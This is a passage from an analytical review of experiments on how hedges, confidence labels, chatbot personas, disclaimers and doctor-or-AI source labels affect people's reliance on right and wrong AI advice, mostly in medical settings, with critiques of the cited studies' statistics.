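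Kim and colleagues placed these hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. Because half the answers were wrong, rejecting every hedged answer would have meant rejecting as many right ones as wrong ones. The hedges probably helped because they led more people to check the answers. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported doing their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23.0% when it didn't.

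Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" may also have made people warier of the system's other answers. Participants in the first-person group accepted 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67.0% in the control group, though these estimates are imprecise.

People did best without the AI, which is unsurprising when it is wrong half the time. For a rough idea of how accurate it would need to be, suppose that the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same as the AI's accuracy $a$ rose. Compared with having no AI, unhedged answers add 10.6 points of accuracy when the AI is right and cost 31.7 points when it is wrong, so access breaks even when

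$$10.6\,a = 31.7\,(1-a), \qquad a \approx 0.75$$

With first-person hedges, the same calculation gives about 0.58, so hedges lower the accuracy at which an AI becomes worth consulting. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably trust a better system more, and the questions the AI got wrong seem to have been harder.

### How much text surrounds the hedge

Other experiments have found far larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people would go along with an answer depending on its opening phrase. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, although it means nearly the same as "I'm pretty sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the 16-point gap between those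 two phrases may come down to four people.

The gap between 4% and 96% is much larger than any effect in the medical experiment, probably because of the task. In the trivia game that Zhou and colleagues adapted for their study, players see the opening words of an answer but never the answer itself, so they can judge only by the phrase. A participant in the medical experiment who read "I'm not sure, but it seems like" then saw a fluent explanation with links to sources. A patient using a chatbot is in much the same position, so the smaller effect is the better guide to how wording influences patients.

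Smyth (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a short hedge at the start of an answer.

Showing the uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions drawn from the same collection that Kim and colleagues had used, again with four wrong AI answers. Everyone with the same question read the same text. Some saw no uncertainty information, and others saw one of three displays:

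- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the argument
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model's token probability was lower.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not increase agreement. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. No display reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps readers took the unshaded words as verified, or treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The scores also came from the model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept cases in which it was confident and wrong, because current models behave that way.

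### Confidence labels on right and wrong advice

An experimenter can separate the effect of a confidence signal from the quality of the signal by scripting both. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues did this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 adults and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants solved a puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles, which made it useful, because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

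For eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The label was reversed for seven puzzles and moderate for the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with matching labels, but by only 2 points with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also scored two kinds of mistake. Automation bias measures how often people who had the right answer gave it up after receiving wrong advice, relative to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias measures how often people who had a wrong answer kept it after receiving right advice, relative to how often they corrected it. A score above 1 on either measure means that the mistake was more common than the correct response.

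| Label | Automation bias (wrong advice) | Conservatism bias (right advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the advice | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Reversed | 0.46 | 6.29 |

Confident wrong advice led more people to abandon a right answer than hesitant wrong advice did, but 0.46 is below 1, so most people kept their right answer. Confidence had its largest effect when the advice was right. When the AI was right but only "slightly" confident, people mostly kept their own wrong answers. Automation bias is a narrow measure of overreliance here because it excludes people who switched from one wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer.

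The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when a label did not fit, but the same pattern would appear if they had simply followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice. When advice is wrong, a reversed label is a "highly confident" one, so the effect of calibration can't be separated from the effect of confidence.

The 2-point gain also doesn't show how much harm ordinary overconfidence does. An overconfident chatbot typically sounds sure of nearly everything, so users learn little from its confidence. A reversed label is worse because it steers them towards the errors and away from the right answers. Accuracy still improved when the label was moderate, which suggests an uninformative signal does less harm than a misleading one. The size of the contrast is uncertain too, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. The puzzles with fitting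 labels may have differed in other ways, such as how easily people could recognise a right answer.

Participants rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than with low confidence (1.87). Ratings differed much less between appropriate confidence labels (2.21) and inappropriate ones (2.09). People were also less willing to use a system that says "I'm not sure". These preferences give companies a commercial reason to leave out expressions of doubt.

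### The same phrase from different advisers

People's interpretation of a phrase varies. Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play their trivia game with two agents, using the same 30 geography questions for both. Each agent used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 questions. For the other ten, one agent expressed certainty and the other expressed doubt.

| Type of phrase | Reliance on the confident agent | Reliance on the unconfident agent |
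|---|---|---|
| Certain | 95.2% | – |
| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Uncertain | – | 9.6% |

People relied on the moderate phrases more when they came from the agent that usually sounded unsure, with a difference of 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's". This is probably because "I'm pretty sure" sounds like a strong endorsement next to "It could be", but like an admission of doubt next to "I'm certain". People still rated the unsure agent as less competent than the confident one (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35), and fewer would play with it again (39.8%, compared with 74%).

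The evidence for the overall difference of 5 points is weaker than the paper implies. Its significance test treats 1,000 resamplings of the data as separate observations, which makes almost any difference look certain. Fifty people judged 20 moderate phrases from each agent, so 5 points is a little over two standard errors if every judgement is independent. That is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of an effect.

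People's reliance on an answer also varies with its subject. In another experiment, five agents used the same mix of phrases to answer questions in different fields. People relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time in mathematics and 49.6% in law, and on uncertain phrases 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 7.3% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as calculators, even though a language model answers a sum by predicting text.

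Polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" had a smaller effect on people's reliance on a model than the 30% increase Zhou and colleagues report in the abstract of their paper's 2025 version. In the 2024 version, adding greetings raised reliance by 1.7% on average. The 30% in that version was the difference in reliance between groups of participants who formed different impressions of how competent the greeting agent was. People who find an agent competent may rely on it for many reasons, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of a greeting.

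### Certainty and error in five languages

A phrase can also mean different things in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) compared English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin in two steps. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in each language, prompting them with examples to express certainty or doubt. Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions were, and a program trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' expressions.

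GPT-4o's wording followed each language's norms for expressing confidence. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers, while 59% of its Japanese answers contained weak expressions. Among the answers that sounded certain, 11% of the English ones and 18% of the Mandarin ones were wrong.

In the second step, bilingual people played the trivia game in English and in their other language, with 45 participants for each language pair. Mandarin was excluded because the models produced too few weak expressions in it. French speakers relied on expressions of each strength about as much as they did in English. German speakers did the same with weak and moderate expressions but relied somewhat less on strong ones. Japanese speakers relied more on expressions of every strength in Japanese than in English. Readers seem to take hedges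 less seriously as warnings where hedging is customary.

Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the share of certain-sounding answers that were wrong by the share of certain-sounding answers that people relied on. They call the result overreliance risk.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on certain wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o: certain answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
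| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: certain answers that were wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: overreliance risk | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The risk is a forecast, since nobody in this study accepted a wrong exam answer. It assumes that people would treat MMLU answers like geography trivia and would be no better at spotting the wrong ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a hard question in an unfamiliar field, but someone who knows the subject would catch some of the errors.

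The figures also cover only answers that sound certain, so they don't measure how often users of each language would be misled overall. For GPT-4o, 42% of English answers sound certain and 7.5% of those would mislead users, which is 3.1% of all English answers. The equivalent share is 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, where no more than 41% of answers could have used strong expressions. By this count, German speakers face at least as much risk from confident errors as Japanese speakers, although Japanese speakers' greater reliance on hedged answers would add to their total risk.

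Some of the variation has little to do with wording. The smaller Llama model got only 23% of the German questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so most of its answers would have been wrong however it phrased them. GPT-4o's answers were wrong less often when they sounded certain, while Llama's were wrong about as often whether they sounded certain or not.

None of these experiments gave the adviser a profession. Participants took advice from "AI System A", a trivia agent or an unnamed system, so the results can't show how people would read the same words from a chatbot presented as a doctor. The findings on context make their reaction hard to predict. People who expect doctors to be sure might treat a doctor's "I'm not certain" as a serious warning, or they might attribute it to professional caution and follow the advice anyway, much as Japanese readers seem to do with customary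 hedges.

### Hedging every answer or only the doubtful ones

Hedging every answer would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Suppose 70 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones accept 90% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones. Hedging every answer would reduce the number of wrong answers they accept from 27 to 15, but increase the number of right answers they reject from 7 to 35.

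| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 10% | 90% |
| All 100 | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 doubtful ones (20 wrong, 10 right) | 59 of 70 | 19 of 30 | 16% | 63% |
| 30 at random (9 wrong, 21 right) | 55 of 70 | 23 of 30 | 22% | 78% |

Hedging every answer makes users accept 12 fewer wrong answers but also 28 fewer right ones. Hedging only the doubtful answers makes them accept 8 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones. Placing the same number of hedges at random makes them accept about 4 fewer wrong answers and about 8 fewer right ones, which is worse than not hedging if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one.

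Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one often aren't equally harmful, and the best policy depends on how harmful each is. Compared with hedging only the doubtful answers, hedging everything leads users to accept 4 fewer wrong answers but reject 24 more right ones. It is therefore the better policy if accepting a wrong answer is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for advice on drug doses.

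The example assumes that users who reject an answer end up without one. In the medical experiment, participants could look for a better answer, which probably explains why random hedges raised accuracy there. Suppose users look up every answer they reject and get 75% of those questions right, close to the accuracy of the group with no AI. They would then get about 70 answers right if the chatbot never hedges, 71 with random hedges, 72 with hedges everywhere and 75 with hedges on the doubtful answers. Hedging everything is no longer harmful, but users would have to look up 50 answers, compared with 22 when the hedges are on the doubtful ones, and few people would keep looking up that many.

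Constant hedging might also stop working. The example assumes that acceptance of hedged answers stays at 50%, but the Japanese results suggest that people discount hedges they see all the time. If acceptance rose to 80%, overreliance would return to 80%.

A puzzle experiment supports targeting hedges at wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people viewed recordings of a person telling an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The participants couldn't see the piece the AI had chosen and had to judge from its message whether it was the intended one. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and the researchers added a hedge to wrong placements only, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements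 and 74% of right ones. The more precise description accounts for part of this improvement.

However, the researchers could target those hedges perfectly because they knew which placements were wrong, whereas a deployed model has to rely on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to decide where to hedge, people followed the hedges but made no better decisions. The model's uncertainty was higher for a wrong placement than for a right one only about 55% of the time, so the hedges were targeted little better than the random ones in the example.

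How well a model can hedge its wrong answers more than its right ones depends on the task. In Smyth's experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, rewording explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Before adding hedges, a developer can check whether the model is more uncertain on the questions it gets wrong. This requires a set of graded answers but no human participants.

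## Chatbots that speak with authority, and warnings that they may be wrong

Companies can give a chatbot an authoritative manner or add a general warning that it makes mistakes. Either can change how users take everything it writes, whereas a hedge qualifies a single answer. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger et al., 2024) compared the two approaches with 594 participants. According to a summary in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), how assertively the agent wrote changed people's trust, but disclaimers about its limitations did not.

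Degachi and colleagues describe assertiveness as a way to calibrate trust, but that would work only if the chatbot wrote more assertively when it was more likely to be right.

An authoritative manner doesn't always increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people read paragraphs with or without persuasive cues, including urgency, appeals to authority and claims that other people agreed. Trust averaged 3.90 with the cues and 3.97 without them. The participants were highly educated and comfortable with technology, and they may have recognised the cues as sales language.

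Both of these experiments measured trust rather than reliance.

### A health-department chatbot for village health workers

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, measured reliance among 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who are community health workers, in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs are typically women with a high-school education who support mothers and newborns in their own communities. Those in the study had done the job for about 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

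The researchers wrote four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot and showed them as still images. The versions gave the same health information but attributed it differently. These are their answers on when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis:

- Info-Bot simply stated that the vaccine should be given at birth, or within the first year if missed.
- ASHA-Bot wrote that 84% of ASHAs in the area give it at birth.
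- ASHA-Friend-Bot attributed the advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".
- Health-Dept-Bot began "As per Health Department guidelines" and had the department's emblem as its picture.

Each worker judged answers to two routine questions like this one and two harder ones, in which the official guidance clashed with local circumstances. In one harder case, a mother wanted to give birth in a clinic or hospital but her family objected. About half of the answers were wrong. After each answer, the worker said whether she would follow it.

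Wadhwa and colleagues summarise these decisions as calibrated trust:

$$\text{calibrated trust} = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong})$$

The second term is overreliance. A worker who follows all of the advice or none of it scores zero. A worker who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100%.

| Chatbot | Routine: right advice followed | Routine: wrong advice followed | Routine: calibrated trust | Hard: right advice followed | Hard: wrong advice followed | Hard: calibrated trust |
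|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3% | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4% |
| ASHA-Bot | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5% | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4% | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8% |

Workers' trust was by far the best calibrated with Health-Dept-Bot, at 81.4% on routine questions and slightly more on hard ones. They followed nearly all of its correct advice and almost none of its wrong advice. They followed nearly all of ASHA-Friend-Bot's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

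These percentages come from small numbers of decisions. The 9.1% means that workers followed one wrong answer out of 11, and the 7.1% means one out of 14. Across both kinds of question, they followed 2 of Health-Dept-Bot's 25 wrong answers, 18 of Info-Bot's 33 and 34 of ASHA-Friend-Bot's 36. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but the true size of the effect could be quite different from what was measured.

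The study also used only five questions of each kind, and the researchers did not balance them perfectly across the chatbots, so Health-Dept-Bot may have received more of the errors that were easy to spot. The paper's regression estimates for the chatbots are identical for routine and hard questions, so they probably come from one analysis of all the answers and shouldn't be counted as two separate confirmations.

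The workers liked Health-Dept-Bot, the safest chatbot, least. They chose ASHA-Friend-Bot in 53 of its 61 pairwise comparisons and Health-Dept-Bot in 11 of its comparisons. One worker called Health-Dept-Bot "too formal and heavy". A company that chose its chatbot's manner based on user preference would have picked ASHA-Friend-Bot, whose errors the workers almost always followed.

### Why the official voice helped

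Wadhwa and colleagues think the official tone interrupted the workers' routine and made them check the advice. One worker said she already knew the right answer, "but when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared."

Slowing down helps only if people have something to compare the advice with. These workers did, because the questions came from the government's training curriculum for ASHAs. The official voice seems more likely to have reminded them of what they had learned than to have just made them suspicious. Another worker said that it took her back to her training days. Suspicion alone would have made them reject more right advice as well, but they followed 35 of Health-Dept-Bot's 39 right answers.

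The wording may also have made Health-Dept-Bot's errors easier to catch. In the case of the family that objects to a hospital birth, its wrong answer was that department guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist, which a trained worker can recognise as false. ASHA-Friend-Bot's wrong answer was that an ASHA at the local health centre had stopped counselling when the family resisted, which could easily be true and which nothing in the training contradicts. So the attribution changed what the chatbot claimed, even though the researchers kept the recommendation the same.

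Peer stories could make workers doubt their training. ASHA-Friend-Bot wrongly told one worker that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule, but the chatbot added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she thought it might be an update she hadn't been trained on.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that trusting other ASHAs usually serves these workers well. Fellow ASHAs know which advice families will accept and which clinics people can reach. The chatbot received the same trust without having a real colleague's experience or her reasons to be careful about what she recommends.

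These results therefore don't suggest that an official voice would protect patients. A patient who reads "As per Health Department guidelines" usually hasn't studied the guidelines, so the phrase might only make a wrong answer more persuasive, as Oppenheimer's name did for the Yale students in Hovland and Weiss. Asking health workers about topics outside their training could test this. If the tone itself makes people careful, the workers should still follow fewer of Health-Dept-Bot's errors than Info-Bot's. If it instead reminds them of the guidelines, that difference should disappear.

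The study also provides little evidence about confident wording, because Info-Bot and Health-Dept-Bot gave equally direct instructions, without hedges. Health-Dept-Bot differed in whose authority it claimed, which was an institution's rather than an individual expert's.

### Two kinds of emergency physician

The ASHAs read prepared answers, so no model was acting out a persona. In *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making* (Gomez, Yin and colleagues, 2024), people talked to GPT-4, which was prompted to act as an emergency physician.

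Participants read about someone who was ill, such as a friend's four-year-old nephew with stomach pain and bloody diarrhoea. They rated the urgency on a slider from 0 to 100, divided equally into four levels: self-care, non-urgent, urgent and emergency. They then discussed the case with the model, which could ask up to three questions before recommending one of the four levels. Afterwards, they rated the urgency again. Each person did this for five cases. The analysis covers 49 people, most of them women and under 25.

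The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the physician. They prompted the "rational" version to be solution-oriented, confident and knowledgeable, and to justify its questions. They prompted the "empathic" version to be sensitive and warm. Participants rated the rational version as more analytical (4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.71), but their ratings of warmth were not significantly different.

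The two versions influenced people about equally. The weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that people moved towards the model's recommendation, averaged 0.62 for the rational physician and 0.63 for the empathic one. Trust ratings were also nearly identical, at 3.55 and 3.52 out of 5. With so few participants, the true difference in the weight of advice could be as large as about 0.2 in either direction.

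A weight of 0.6 is about twice the typical figure for numerical estimates, but it is probably inflated because Gomez and colleagues ignored the direction in which people moved their ratings. Suppose someone rates a case at 40, the model recommends "urgent", which counts as 62.5 (the middle of that band), and she lowers her rating to 31. She has moved 9 points away from the advice, but the formula gives a weight of 9/22.5 = 0.4, as if she had moved towards it.

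People who already agree with the model can also get very high scores. Someone who starts at 60 and moves to 65 after the model recommends "urgent" has a weight of 5/2.5 = 2, although she chose the same level both times. The researchers removed 19 of the 245 results as outliers, probably including the most extreme cases of this kind.

The accuracy comparison doesn't depend on that formula. Participants chose the correct level in 35% of cases before the conversation and 47% after it. The rational physician was right 55% of the time and the empathic one 50%, so participants would have done slightly better if they had always followed the model. Their confidence also rose, from 3.58 to 3.85 out of 5, though they still got more than half of the cases wrong.

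People who were less sure of their first answer followed the model's advice more. Each extra point of initial confidence, on the five-point scale, was associated with a weight of advice about 0.18 lower. This deference is reasonable when the model is more accurate than the user, as it was here on average. But it also leaves the least certain people most exposed to the model's mistakes, some of which were systematic. The model failed to identify the cases that needed only self-care, although participants had recognised a few of them on their own.

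That failure resembles what Abdullahi and colleagues found, where medical models sent more patients to hospital when given the role of an emergency physician. But we can't attribute this failure to the role, because both groups talked to a chatbot in that role. Gomez and colleagues compared two bedside manners. To measure the role's effect, they would also have needed a version with no medical role. Their main measures also combine responses to right and wrong advice, so they don't show how often people accepted a wrong recommendation.

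### From a role prompt to an accepted error

Researchers could extend this design to test both halves of the question directly. They would randomly assign people to talk to the same live model, prompted either as a physician ("You are a physician") or as a helpful assistant, without telling them which. The cases would have known answers, so the researchers could record how often the model was wrong in each group and how often people accepted its wrong answers.

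They would need both numbers because a role could move them in opposite directions. Suppose that the model is wrong in 30% of cases without the role and 25% with it, but that people accept 60% of its errors without the role and 80% with it:

$$\text{no role: } 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18 \qquad \text{physician: } 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.20$$

The role would make the model more accurate and still leave users with more wrong answers that they believed.

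Recording how people check the advice would also help. Degachi and colleagues had 57 people research a health topic with one of two live search agents, which differed in warmth and formality. They report that persona design is a promising way to influence how often people use the source pages, and that its effect on checking depends on people's health literacy (their ability to find and understand health information). A physician role might therefore lead people to accept errors partly by making them feel no need to open the links.

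Telling users about the role should be a separate part of the experiment, because a visible role also works as a source label, and the effect of such a label isn't always obvious. Degachi and colleagues cite research in which users were less likely to see agents as competent when the agents referred to professionals at a local hospital. Presenting a chatbot as an expert may therefore have a different effect from having it cite one.

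### Warnings about the chatbot as a whole

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a stronger warning with 508 adults, who read a conversation with a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

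The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

The warning may have had no significant effect because people didn't take it in, since 55% of participants failed a question about it. However, the effect was still not significant when those participants were excluded. The information about sunscreen was also correct, so warned readers had no errors to catch, and a warning that lowered their trust would have made them more sceptical of good advice. The experiment shows that a general warning may not change people's opinion of a chatbot, but it can't show whether the warning would have helped them reject bad advice.

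A second experiment, with 1,059 people, used the same information but attributed it to either ChatAI or a human scientist. Even without a warning about the chatbot, people rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96).

The researchers also varied how the text appeared. Some participants saw it all at once, and others saw a chat unfold gradually with typing indicators. The unfolding chat made both sources seem more objective, although a typing indicator has no bearing on accuracy. Chatbots normally show answers this way, so studies that use still images may underestimate how credible chatbots seem in practice.

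Warnings can change what people plan to do, at least when the warnings suggest an action. In a 32-person study of conversational assistants, participants who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting on the medical advice.

### A warning attached to every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad. They gave 400 people in the United States two difficult logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They also asked them to count the objects in two photographs, one of a jar of 403 chickpeas and one of a jar of 856 jellybeans. Participants answered on their own, read prepared advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time. Correct answers earned a small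 bonus.

One group saw ordinary advice. Each of the other three groups saw a different change to it:

- a disclaimer at the end of every answer, telling readers to verify the information because the model might not know their full context
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low token probability
- an argument for the answer that left out the answer itself, so that readers had to work it out.

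These results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, because otherwise the participant had no decision to make. The last column applies the calibrated-trust formula to Bo and colleagues' figures.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27% |
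| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21% |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made people follow correct advice less often, though those declines were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer group followed correct advice somewhat more often.

Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, rather than subtracting one from the other. The disclaimer significantly raised this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), but neither rate changed significantly on its own.

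This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers' main table has 36 comparisons with the ordinary advice and does not correct for their number, so about two would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none of the changes had any effect. The disclaimer also did not clearly improve what people ultimately care about, since the share of correct final answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

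When people estimated the number of jellybeans in a jar, the disclaimer made them move less towards the model's estimate, but did not reliably improve the ratio of good to bad reliance. Advice may be harder to check on this task than on the logic questions. People who doubt an argument about a logic question can reread the question and look for the flaw, but if they doubt an estimate of 700 jellybeans, they can only look at the jar again.

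If this is right, a warning works best when readers can act on it, much as the official voice worked for trained ASHAs. But relative to their first attempt, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who saw ordinary advice, so if the warning made them check more carefully, the extra checking took little time.

The highlighting results appear to conflict with those of Villavicencio and colleagues, who found that shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Bo and colleagues reminded participants what the colours meant on every page with advice, and had them commit to an answer first. Either difference might explain why their highlighting made people more cautious. Participants who saw the highlighting also rated the model's advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did.

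People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had handled the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the model than after they made the right choice. Only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice.

Because participants answered first, all of these warnings were probably more useful to them than they would be to a patient. Participants who doubted the model could return to their own answer, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't have one. The participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed warning that they see constantly, and suggest showing it only where errors are especially likely.

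## Labelling advice as coming from a doctor, a nurse or an AI

To isolate the effect of a source label, researchers keep the answer the same and change only who supposedly gave it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using medical answers that physicians had rated for accuracy. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

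### Physicians' and GPT-3's answers under random labels

The researchers took 150 patients' questions, with physicians' answers, from HealthTap, an online health service. They had text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, 56% of which counted as high accuracy and 44% as low. The experiments used 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 physicians' answers, typically between 40 and 50 words long. About 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and each person read ten answers.

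In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated the answers without any label:

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

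Participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as any others, since none of the differences in the last column was significant. The physicians' low scores may reflect their writing as much as their advice. One answer about taping fingers was full of typing errors, and participants found the physicians' answers harder to understand than the AI's.

In the third experiment, the survey told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, whoever had really written the answers. These are the average ratings of trustworthiness:

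| Answer written by | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

The doctor label significantly raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers, but not in the low-accuracy ones. It did not significantly change people's willingness to follow any kind of answer. For low-accuracy answers, willingness averaged 3.69 with both the doctor and AI labels.

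Shekar and colleagues analysed each kind of answer separately and report no test of whether the effect of a doctor label differed between them. They nonetheless suggest that a doctor's name and a good answer reinforce each other, which would mean that the label increases trust mainly where the advice deserves it. Only about 33 people saw each label, so the 0.16-point difference for low-accuracy answers is uncertain by roughly a third of a point either way. The label might have raised trust in poor answers as much as in good ones.

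The wording of the questionnaire may explain why the label affected trust but not willingness to follow the advice. The question about willingness began "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question", even for people who had just read that an AI wrote the answers. The question about trust had no such introduction.

The doctor label seems to have lost its advantage when "assisted by AI" was added. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found a similar drop among 1,276 adults who rated a fictional physician. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 when the physician used it for administration and 3.15 when the physician used it for treatment.

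*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also varied the true author and the label separately, in a survey of 142 people. Participants trusted text by a language model more than text by human professionals, but they trusted both kinds more when the label named a human professional. In both studies, people rated AI text more highly when it had a human label. The highest rating in the table above, 4.55, is for accurate AI answers that people believed a doctor had written.

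### How wrong the low-accuracy answers were

The physicians who rated accuracy could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. An answer with three ratings of "maybe" and one "yes" went into the low-accuracy group, although no physician had answered "no". Willingness to follow low-accuracy answers is therefore not the same as overreliance.

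The four physicians also knew they were rating an AI. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians rate the answers without knowing who had written them, and compared these ratings with those from three of the original four. Each answer's score combined three physicians' ratings, with a maximum of 9.

| Raters | Physicians' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the source | 8.1 | 7.0 |
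| Did not know the source | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Both groups of raters scored the physicians' answers about the same, so the lower score for AI answers can't come from one group being stricter overall. The experts probably scored those answers lower because they knew an AI had written them. If so, some answers ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because of their label, and the participants who trusted those answers were less mistaken than the paper's title implies.

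The model's age has more influence on the share of bad answers than on the effect of labels. Current models make fewer medical errors than GPT-3 did, but their answers are longer and more polished, which may make the remaining errors harder to notice.

### A human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

None of Shekar and colleagues' labels gave an AI a professional title. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested such a title in a preregistered experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. They randomly assigned each person to one of three sources:

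- "Nurse Dobson", a licensed registered nurse replying through an online patient portal
- an "AI nurse", described as a custom-trained system that simulates a health professional using medical data
- ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose AI that was not built for clinical use.

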